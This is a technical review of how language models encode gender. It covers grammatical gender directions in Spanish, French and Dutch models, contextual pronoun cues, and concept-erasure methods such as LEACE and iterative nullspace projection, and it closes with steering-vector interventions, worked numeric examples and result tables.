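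The templates keep the topic of the sentence the same for all nouns, which removes confounds such as the nursing example in the section on means. But the nouns can still differ in ways other than gender. In both languages, many abstract nouns are feminine, such as those ending in "-ción" in Spanish and "-tion" in French. The difference of means may therefore reflect abstractness or the spelling of the ending as well as gender.

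To evaluate the direction, Xiao and Li removed it from every embedding and computed two scores. One is the share of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns that disappears. The other is the share of the gap between male and female forms of occupations, such as "actor" and "actriz", that remains. A direction that contains only grammatical gender should score high on both. These are the results without any weighting of the nouns:

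| Model | Noun gap removed, templates | Noun gap removed, Wikipedia | Occupation gap kept, templates | Occupation gap kept, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BETO, Spanish | 98.0% | 96.6% | 92.1% | 91.4% |
| mBERT, Spanish | 97.7% | 97.0% | 78.3% | 81.2% |
| XLM-R, Spanish | 95.7% | 94.8% | 82.9% | 85.9% |
| CamemBERT, French | 98.9% | 98.2% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| mBERT, French | 96.8% | 95.7% | 76.7% | 74.2% |
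| XLM-R, French | 98.0% | 96.4% | 75.9% | 77.8% |

Natural sentences were about as good as templates for finding the grammatical direction, although Xiao and Li conclude that templates give the purest one. Templates removed more of the noun gap in all six cases, but by less than two percentage points. On the researchers' main measure, a combined score calculated as a harmonic mean, templates beat natural sentences in only three of the six.

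The high scores for nouns are also partly automatic. Removing the direction of the difference between two group means from every embedding leaves the groups with the same mean in every direction. The study tested this on nouns left out of the estimate, but with thousands of similar nouns, their group means will be almost the same as those of the nouns used in it. This automatic effect also gives the difference of means an unfair advantage over the study's two other methods, a support vector machine and linear discriminant analysis. The difference of means had an average combined score of 0.87, compared with 0.77 and 0.58.

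The printed formulas add some uncertainty because they measure the gaps along the direction the researchers have just removed, where every embedding has a projection of zero. Another passage describes the gaps as lying along a separate direction for semantic gender, estimated from words associated with men and women. The reported scores make sense only if the gaps were measured that way.

Removing grammatical gender left 73 to 92 percent of the gap between male and female occupation words. The models therefore represent people's gender mostly, but not entirely, separately from grammatical gender. A difference vector for "profesor" and "profesora" will contain both, so a researcher who uses it to measure social bias will partly measure grammar.

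Spanish and French are closely related, so they can't show how general this is. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that one internal feature of a language model is among the most informative about grammatical gender in all 15 gender-marking languages it tested. This suggests that models reuse part of their representation of grammatical gender across languages, even though the same object can be masculine in one and feminine in another.

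### Explicit cues in a Dutch model

Dutch job titles are useful for separating lexical from contextual gender. Many have a female form with a suffix, such as "verpleegster" for a female nurse, and an unmarked form, such as "verpleger", which was historically male but now often refers to people of any gender. In "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"), only the subject, "vrouw", shows the plumber's gender.

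In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books (about 26 million words). To find a gender direction, they trained a linear classifier on embeddings of words such as "koning" (king) and "koningin" (queen), using up to 200 occurrences of each word. From about BERT's 20th pass through its training data, the classifier was over 92 percent accurate on words left out of its own training. The classifier did not depend on any single entry of the embedding. The best entry alone gave 77 percent accuracy, but removing it barely affected the full classifier.

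They then projected the job words from 5,148 template sentences onto this direction and recorded whether each fell on the male or the female side. The paper reports how often the side matched the subject's gender. Converting these figures into the share of job words on the female side makes the effect of the subject easier to see:

| Job word | Male subject | Female subject |
|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated job, unmarked form | 7% | 9% |
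| Female-dominated job, unmarked form | 60% | 60% |
| Male-dominated job, female suffix | not tested | 83% |
| Female-dominated job, female suffix | not tested | 97% |

Changing the subject from "the man" to "the woman" hardly changed whether an unmarked job word fell on the male or female side. The type of job made a difference of over 50 points, and for male-dominated jobs, so did the suffix. Klein and colleagues conclude that explicit cues often don't override what the model has learned about jobs, and that it tends to treat unmarked forms as male.

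The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the side of zero is a crude measure. Suppose that "loodgieter" has a score of 3 after "the man" and 1 after "the woman", where positive means male. The cue has moved the embedding by two units, but both versions count as male. The difference vector would reveal the shift:

w · e(x') − w · e(x) = w · d(x)

Here w is the gender direction, and the projection of d(x) is −2. The paper doesn't report these differences, so the subject may have had a consistent effect too small to change the side.

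Zero may also be the wrong boundary for w · e(x). The classifier learns a constant b from the data and places its boundary where w · e(x) + b = 0, but the test as described uses only the sign of w · e(x). If b were −2, the scores of 3 and 1 would become 1 and −1, and both sentences would be classified correctly. Subtracting one score from the other cancels b, so measuring the swap directly would avoid this problem too.

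A third possibility is that the model represents the subject's gender along a different direction. Klein and colleagues estimated their gender direction from words with lexical gender, then applied it to job words whose gender comes from the context. The ELMo classifier was trained on job words and recovered the contextual gender 88 percent of the time. The models and languages differ, so this result doesn't show that the Dutch model contains the same information. Training a classifier on the Dutch job words, with both subjects for every job, would test whether it does.

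Klein and colleagues also argue that the model spreads male information over many entries of the embedding and concentrates female information in a few. They trained a separate classifier on each entry and found that most of the classifiers recognized male words more reliably than female ones. But their data had slightly more male examples (5,170 against 4,798). If an entry is uninformative, its classifier will tend to label every word male because that label is more common, and so recognize all of the male words and none of the female ones. As with the accuracies for ELMo, the asymmetry may come from the classifiers.

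Newer models also show the male default found in the small Dutch model. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared eight newer models' direct answers about who does various tasks with the characters in their generated stories. The stories were more male than the answers in 117 of 176 combinations of model and task. For cooking, the average score was 1.16 on the female side in the answers and 0.94 on the male side in the stories. A model can therefore portray gender differently when asked about it than when gender is incidental, so researchers should not expect a single direction or prompt to capture both.

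### Gender from the wrong person

Gender cues in the context can also have too much influence, so that a cue about one person affects how a model treats another. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, had five models fill blanks in sentences with "he" or "she". In one, a mechanic tells a customer that "BLANK had completed the repair", where the blank refers to the mechanic. In some versions, a preceding sentence used a pronoun for the customer, as in "her car" or "his car".

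The customer's gender gives no information about the mechanic's, but it changed the pronoun choices of all five models, usually towards the customer's pronoun. A female pronoun had a larger effect than a male one. The choices of four models correlated significantly with people's ratings of how female each role is, but most of these correlations disappeared when the sentence about the customer was added. In most of the models, the irrelevant pronoun then predicted the choice better than the stereotype did.

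Kumar and colleagues measured outputs, not embeddings, but their finding matters for difference vectors. When changing "he" to "she" changes the embedding of "secretary", the model may now represent the secretary as a woman, or the change may reflect only that a female pronoun occurs nearby. For a model that reads in both directions, the sentence "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake" can help distinguish these explanations. "She" refers to the secretary, so if the model keeps the two people apart, the embedding of "secretary" should change much more than that of "developer". If both change equally, the difference is evidence that the model represents gender in the sentence, but not that it assigns a gender to either person.

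The same control would help interpret the ELMo result. The classifier predicted the gender of people the pronoun referred to, but the paper doesn't report whether it would have predicted the same gender for someone else in the sentence.

### The limits of a two-valued swap

All of these studies treat gender as having two values, or as a scale between them, because the method compares two points, and any two points define a line. Swapping "he" for "she" measures where an embedding lies along that line, but it can't show whether the line is enough to describe gender.

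In an invented example, the embeddings of "he", "she" and "they" are (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3). The direction from "he" to "she" lies along the first coordinate, on which "they" has a projection of zero. A name that men and women share equally would also have a projection of about zero, and so might "table". The projection therefore doesn't distinguish a word that might refer to a non-binary person from a name that leaves someone's gender unknown or a word for something without a gender. The difference from "he" to "they" is (1, 3), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with the difference from "he" to "she", so finding it requires a second swap, from "he" to "they".

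An and colleagues included names that men and women share, which shows how a model places people between the two ends of the gender direction. They acknowledge that this direction may underrepresent other gender identities. A shared name also differs from a non-binary identity, because it leaves open whether the person is a man or a woman rather than indicating a third gender.

Adding a third gender to the swap is hard because the available pronouns differ from "he" and "she" in other ways too. "They" is usually plural, so changing "he" to "they" often changes number as well as gender, and the verb has to change with it ("he is", "they are"). Neopronouns such as "xe" or "ze" avoid the plural, but *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) notes that models often split them into fragments, which impairs their representation. Neopronouns are also rare, so a difference between "she" and "xe" would include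 the effects of rarity and tokenization along with gender.

A model may also lack a clear representation of some gender-related words. In tests by *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), nearly all models tended to replace neopronouns with more common pronouns, usually "he" or "she". *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) tested how models complete sentences about people and found that one model, T5-3B, consistently gave every gendered term except "a man" and "a woman" a lower probability than a typical random non-human noun. The paper suggests that T5-3B may not have learned that the other terms refer to people. A difference vector for such a term might show little about gender and mostly reflect that the model has rarely seen the word.

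Even a swap between men and women combines several cues. Pronouns, names, nouns such as "sister" and titles such as "Mrs." can all indicate gender, and they can conflict. Cao and Daumé give the example of some drag performers, whom others call "she" on stage and "he" elsewhere. To find out which cues human readers rely on, they edited each kind separately in texts from Wikipedia. They made pronouns neutral, replaced names with an initial and a random surname, changed nouns such as "sister" to neutral ones such as "sibling", and deleted titles.

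The same edits would work for embeddings. A researcher could change only the pronouns, only the names or only the nouns, take the embedding at the same unchanged word each time, and compare the differences. High agreement would suggest that the model combines the cues into one representation of a person's gender, while low agreement would mean that the "gender direction" depends on which cue the researcher chose. Social gender would remain in every version. Cao and Daumé could not remove it from their texts either, because expectations about nurses or librarians don't depend on any fixed list of words.

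## Whether models use the direction

A direction can separate sentences about men from sentences about women and still have no effect on what the model writes. Suppose the first number in a two-dimensional embedding records gender, the second records whether the text is about nursing, and the next layer uses only the second. A classifier can predict gender from this embedding without error, but changing the first number doesn't change the model's output.

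Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it. A feature is linearly represented if some linear function of the embedding predicts it with an error below a stated tolerance. The model uses that representation if altering it produces the corresponding change in the output. Lee and colleagues ask researchers to say which claim they are making and to name the model, layer, feature and data. A classifier trained on embeddings can support only the claim about formation. An and colleagues correlated names' projections with predicted occupations but didn't change the embeddings, so their results don't establish use either.

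Testing whether a model uses the direction requires an intervention. Researchers have tried removing the direction, averaging the two versions of an input, and adding the direction while the model runs.

### Removing the direction

To remove a direction from an embedding e, subtract its projection onto the unit vector u:

e − (e · u) u

Removing the direction from man to woman, (0.8, 0.6), from the invented word vectors in the first section turns both "man" and "woman" into (1.32, −1.76). "King" becomes (−1.68, 2.24) and "queen" becomes (−2.52, 3.36). These are still 1.4 units apart because the difference between "king" and "queen" was not quite parallel to the direction. In real models, much more of the difference between paired words is left. The first component explained 40 percent of the variance in An and colleagues' word pairs for Llama 3.1, so removing it would leave about 60 percent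 of the squared length of those differences.

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* applied this formula to words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled the results to length 1, but left words such as "queen" gendered. An optional second step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word, such as "babysit", is equally far from both. The paper notes that this step can remove a distinction a model may need, since people grandfather a regulation but never grandmother one.

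After neutralization, the direct bias score is zero by construction. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether gender associations remained. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by their original projections, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without using the labels. The clusters matched the original labels for 99.9 percent of the words before neutralization and 92.5 percent after it. When a nonlinear classifier was trained on 1,000 words and tested on 4,000 others, its accuracy was 98.3 percent before neutralization and 88.9 percent after. Results were similar for a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in one entry of each vector, which users can then delete, with clustering accuracy falling from 100 to 85.6 percent.

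Their explanation is that neutralization barely changes the distances between neutral words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The 2016 paper reported such indirect associations and attributed 67 percent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to the gender direction. It did not measure how much indirect bias remained overall.

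The clusters may partly reflect topics. The female list includes "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the male list includes "rookie" and "training camp", so an algorithm that separates sport from clothing and motherhood will recover many of the labels. This makes the result weaker evidence for a hidden representation of gender, but the associations are still a practical problem. Gonen and Goldberg point out that a program that screens job applications could learn from them to prefer men without using the gender direction.

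### Why the information survives

Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding is the he–she direction and the second reflects topics. If the female words average (1, 1) and the male words average (−1, −1), removing the first coordinate still leaves the groups two units apart along the second.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore learned the directions from data. Their method trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction it uses, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats. When they removed the differences within the ten word pairs from 2016 from GloVe embeddings, a linear classifier could still predict gender with 80.7 percent accuracy. Removing ten learned directions instead reduced accuracy to 54.4 percent, and after 35 rounds it was 49.3 percent, no better than guessing.

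They conclude that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. But Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one projection is enough if it removes the difference between the two group means. In the example, that difference lies along (1, 1), and removing this direction gives both groups an average of zero. The iterative method needed 10 to 15 rounds because each classifier's direction depends mainly on the words near the boundary between the groups. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how many dimensions gender occupies.

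*LEACE* (2023) proves that equal means are exactly what is required. A linear classifier's average score for a group is its score for the group's mean, so if the means are equal, the average scores are too. For the usual (convex) measures of error, the classifier then can't beat a constant guess. The paper also derives the smallest change to the embeddings, on average, that makes the means equal. For two groups it amounts to

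e − [mᵀV⁻¹(e − μ) / mᵀV⁻¹m] m

where m is the difference between the group means, μ the overall mean and V the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Like an ordinary projection, this subtracts a multiple of m, but the multiple takes into account how the entries of the embedding vary together. With swapped pairs, m is the mean difference from the earlier section.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If female words are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and male words are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both groups have a mean of zero, but a word is female whenever its two coordinates have the same sign. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example with four points. In practice, a small neural network recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy after Ravfogel and colleagues' procedure, and a nonlinear classifier reached 81.6 percent after the single projection. Another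 type of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance on Ravfogel and colleagues' embeddings, so one classifier's failure to recover a concept doesn't show that the concept has been removed.

The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the means, and only for that population as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this causes a conflict when the concept is correlated with something worth keeping. In the earlier nursing example, the different mix of texts alone separated the means for women and men by 0.6v, where v is the nursing vector. If erasure makes the means equal and keeps v, women and men must differ by −0.6v within each occupation (assuming the same difference in both). A classifier given only texts about nurses can then still detect gender. The paper reports this pattern in chest X-rays, where the presence of a chest tube remained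 detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Swapped pairs avoid the conflict in the data used for erasure because they make gender independent of occupation, but the conflict can return when the same formula is applied to natural text.

Guarantees against nonlinear classifiers need stronger assumptions. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to remove gender from an embedding and another to rebuild the original from the result and a gender label. If the second network rebuilds the embedding perfectly and the first network's output is independent of gender, no classifier can recover gender from that output and no other information is lost. Training may not meet either condition, though, and the proof also assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the embedding. That assumption is false if the embedding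 encodes whether someone is a nurse, for example, because most nurses are women.

### Behaviour after erasure

Whether a classifier can still find gender is weak evidence of whether the system that normally reads the embeddings depended on it. *LEACE* tested for this dependence in a linear classifier that predicts people's professions from BERT embeddings of their biographies. The paper measured bias as the gap between the shares of women and men whose profession the classifier identifies correctly, combined over all professions. Erasing gender reduced this measure from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The classifier had therefore relied on the part of the embedding that the erasure removed.

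Retraining the classifier on the erased embeddings brought the gap back up to 0.158. This is consistent with the guarantee, even though the classifier is linear, because the guarantee covers only the whole population, while the gap compares women and men within the same profession. The retrained classifier could use differences that remained among nurses or among surgeons. Removing a direction can therefore show that a particular system used it, but does not prevent a new system from using a substitute.

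Later layers of a language model can compensate for a removal, as the retrained classifier does, because they may have access to the same information at other tokens or in nonlinear form. A removal that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the concept. An effect is also hard to interpret, because almost any damage to a network makes it worse. To control for this, *LEACE* erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and separately erased the same number of random dimensions. The model's prediction error stayed at 0.69 bits per byte of text after the random erasure but rose to 1.73 after the erasure of parts of speech. A cruder method of erasing parts of speech raised it to 3.24, so that method alone would have greatly exaggerated how much the model depends on them.

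In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time had the largest effect at layer 11, although earlier work had found that linear classifiers predict part of speech most accurately from earlier layers. The layer where a concept is easiest to detect may therefore not be the layer where it most affects the output.

### Averaging the two versions

Removal uses one direction for all inputs. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* instead replaced ELMo's embedding of each text with the midpoint between the original and swapped versions:

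(e(x) + e(x')) / 2 = e(x) + d(x)/2

The method corrects each input with its own difference, so it works even if the differences share no direction. But it requires swapping every text and embedding both versions.

The test was a system that works out which person a pronoun refers to. Half of the test sentences fit an occupational stereotype and the other half go against it, as when "she" refers to the developer. These are the results for sentences in which only the meaning reveals the answer (the scores combine precision and recall, with a maximum of 100):

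| System with GloVe and ELMo | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 79.1 | 49.5 | 29.6 |
| GloVe neutralized | 72.6 | 57.8 | 14.3 |
| GloVe neutralized, ELMo averaged | 71.7 | 60.6 | 11.1 |
| Retrained on original and swapped texts | 65.9 | 64.9 | 1.0 |

Averaging ELMo's embeddings accounts for only the last 3.2 points of the reduction from 29.6 to 11.1. It might have accounted for more if the researchers had applied it first, because the two kinds of embedding probably share some gender information.

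The remaining 11.1 points probably come from the system's other inputs, such as the GloVe vectors for the pronouns, which the 2016 method deliberately leaves gendered. A sentence and its swapped version have the same midpoint, so if the swap is exactly reversible, the averaged ELMo embeddings are identical for "he" and "she", and the system can't use them to distinguish the two versions. The paper instead takes the gap as a sign that it is hard to remove bias from embeddings completely.

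Averaging also keeps the occupation's own association with gender. In the earlier invented example, "nurse" was at (−1, 2) with "he" and (1, 2) with "she", so the midpoint is (0, 2), which keeps the 2 that marks nursing as typically female. A system with another source of information about the pronoun can still match the pronoun to that association.

Retraining on swapped data almost eliminated the gap, although the ELMo embeddings still contained the same information. The system had stopped relying on that information in a stereotyped way. This is the clearest example here of the difference between what can be read from an embedding and what a system uses. The average score over both kinds of sentence rose slightly, from 64.3 to 65.4, because gains on anti-stereotyped sentences outweighed losses on stereotyped ones.

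*Rewriting History* (2025) applied the same idea to language model pretraining. Swapping the pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions narrowed the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences in models of two sizes. The training also changed the embeddings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models stopped representing the association or stopped using it.

### Adding a gender vector at the last layer

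Adding a concept vector to an embedding tests whether more of the concept in the embedding produces more of it in the output. Park and colleagues did this with the final embedding of texts such as "Long live the", for which Llama 2's most likely next word was "king". They added a multiple of a gender vector, increasing the multiplier in steps from 0 to 0.4. At 0.1 the most likely word was "Queen", and from 0.2 on it was "queen". At 0.4, "king" was no longer among the five most likely words, which included "lady" and "woman".

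The ratio between the probabilities of "King" and "king" stayed about the same, so the vector changed gender largely without changing capitalization. A vector for gender alone would also have left the ratio between "Queen" and "queen" unchanged, but "Queen" was more likely at first and "queen" was more likely by 0.2.

Their vector, C⁻¹g, came from pairs of output words and not from swapped texts (g and C are the gender direction and covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, as before). Adding it changes the log ratio of "queen" to "king" by

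α gᵀC⁻¹(u(queen) − u(king))

The text x doesn't appear in this formula, so the change is the same for every text and can be calculated without running the model. After producing the final embedding, the model only compares it with the output words. The experiment therefore confirms that the word vectors have the geometry the theory predicts, and that the shift is large enough to change the top word. It can't show whether earlier layers use a gender direction to interpret a text about a king, because testing that requires intervening before the last layer.

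### Steering gender in earlier layers

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, intervened inside eight open models with 1.8 to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model sentences and asked which gender each sentence indicated. They scored each sentence by taking the probability that the model's next word would be female, such as "she" or "woman", and subtracting the probability that it would be male. They then computed two vectors. The first was the ordinary difference between the mean embeddings of sentences with female and male scores. For the second, they measured embeddings relative to the average of the neutral sentences and gave more weight to sentences with stronger scores.

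During a new run, they removed the embeddings' projection onto the vector at one layer, for every token. The table gives the typical size of the score (its root mean square) on other sentences. It is 0 if the model never favours either gender and 1 if it is always certain:

| Model | Before | Ordinary difference removed | Weighted difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
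| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

One direction at one layer carried most of what Mistral Nemo used to answer the question, but less than half of what OLMo 2 used. The weighted vector did better in six models, but in most of them it also came from a different layer, so the weighting may not explain all of the advantage.

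Cyberey and colleagues call the score a measure of bias, but about half of their sentences kept words that state a gender, and for those a strong score is correct. A score near zero means the model's answers largely stop reflecting gender, even where the text states it. The table is therefore better evidence that the models use the direction than that removing it makes them fairer. The vectors also come from late layers and from the model's answers to the same kind of question, so they may partly represent an upcoming answer of "female" or "male" rather than the gender of the person in the text.

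Cyberey and colleagues helped to separate these possibilities by applying the vector for Qwen 1.8B to a different task, in which the model fills a blank in a sentence with a pronoun. The projections had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's preference for female over male pronouns, but removing them did not correct many of the male-biased answers. Most sentences had a positive (female) projection even where the model preferred "he", so zero was the wrong boundary, as it may have been in the Dutch study. The intervention worked better after the researchers recentred the embeddings using a third of the new sentences. Reversing the projection's sign, by subtracting twice its value, roughly reversed the model's preferences, an effect that mere damage to the embeddings would be unlikely to produce.

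*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) added gender vectors to a search model. At the input embeddings, adding a vector in either direction shrank the gap between the scores of male and female versions of a document. The paper leaves open whether the vectors neutralized gender or just added noise. In later attention heads, the vectors shifted the scores in the expected direction, but those heads also match search terms to documents, so the vectors may have changed more than gender.

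Random vectors are another way to check whether an edit changes a model's answers only by damaging the model. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) removed a gender direction from the image embeddings at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The test used 20 images for each of four occupations. Removing the direction led to fewer female answers, and the share for nurses fell to 30 percent. Adding the direction led to more female answers, while a random change of the same size had neither effect. The paper attributes the remaining 30 percent to gender information in other directions, tokens and layers.

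### Correlated directions and redundant copies

Comparing a gender direction with a random vector doesn't show whether its effect comes from gender or from a related concept mixed into it. Suppose the mean difference is (1, 0.1), where the first number is gender and the second is nursing, and the model's next word depends only on nursing. Adding ten times this vector raises nursing by 1, and the model writes more about nurses. A researcher may conclude that the model uses gender, although the first number had no effect. Large multiples make this mistake more likely because they turn a small nursing component into a large change.

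Redundancy can cause the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that a model doesn't use a direction when it does. If two parts of an embedding both record gender and the next layer uses whichever is larger, removing either part alone may change nothing, even though the model depends on the pair. Inconsistent effects, like those in Braun's experiments, are also ambiguous. The model may use a different direction for some inputs, or the mean difference may describe those inputs badly.

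Swapped pairs allow a more controlled test, because they show how far a real change of gender moves the embedding. Lee and colleagues describe a method that replaces one part of an embedding with the same part from another input. For a single direction u and a swapped pair, this means running the model on x with the embedding

e(x) + (d(x) · u) u

For king and queen in the first example, d(x) is (3, 4) and its projection onto (0.8, 0.6) is 4.8. Adding the projected part moves the embedding of "king" from (2, 5) to (5.84, 7.88), close to "queen" at (5, 9). The researcher then compares the effect on the output with the effect of inserting the whole swapped embedding, e(x'), at the same place. If the whole embedding changes the log odds of "she" against "he" by 2 and the projected part changes them by 1.5, the direction accounts for about three-quarters of the effect. If the whole embedding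 has no effect, the model must be getting the person's gender from other tokens or not using it for that output, and the experiment provides no evidence about u.

This keeps the change to a realistic size and shows when redundancy at other tokens hides an effect, but it doesn't separate gender from nursing. To separate them, the researcher also needs pairs that change the occupation but keep the gender. If u also accounts for much of the effect of these swaps, it is not a direction for gender alone.
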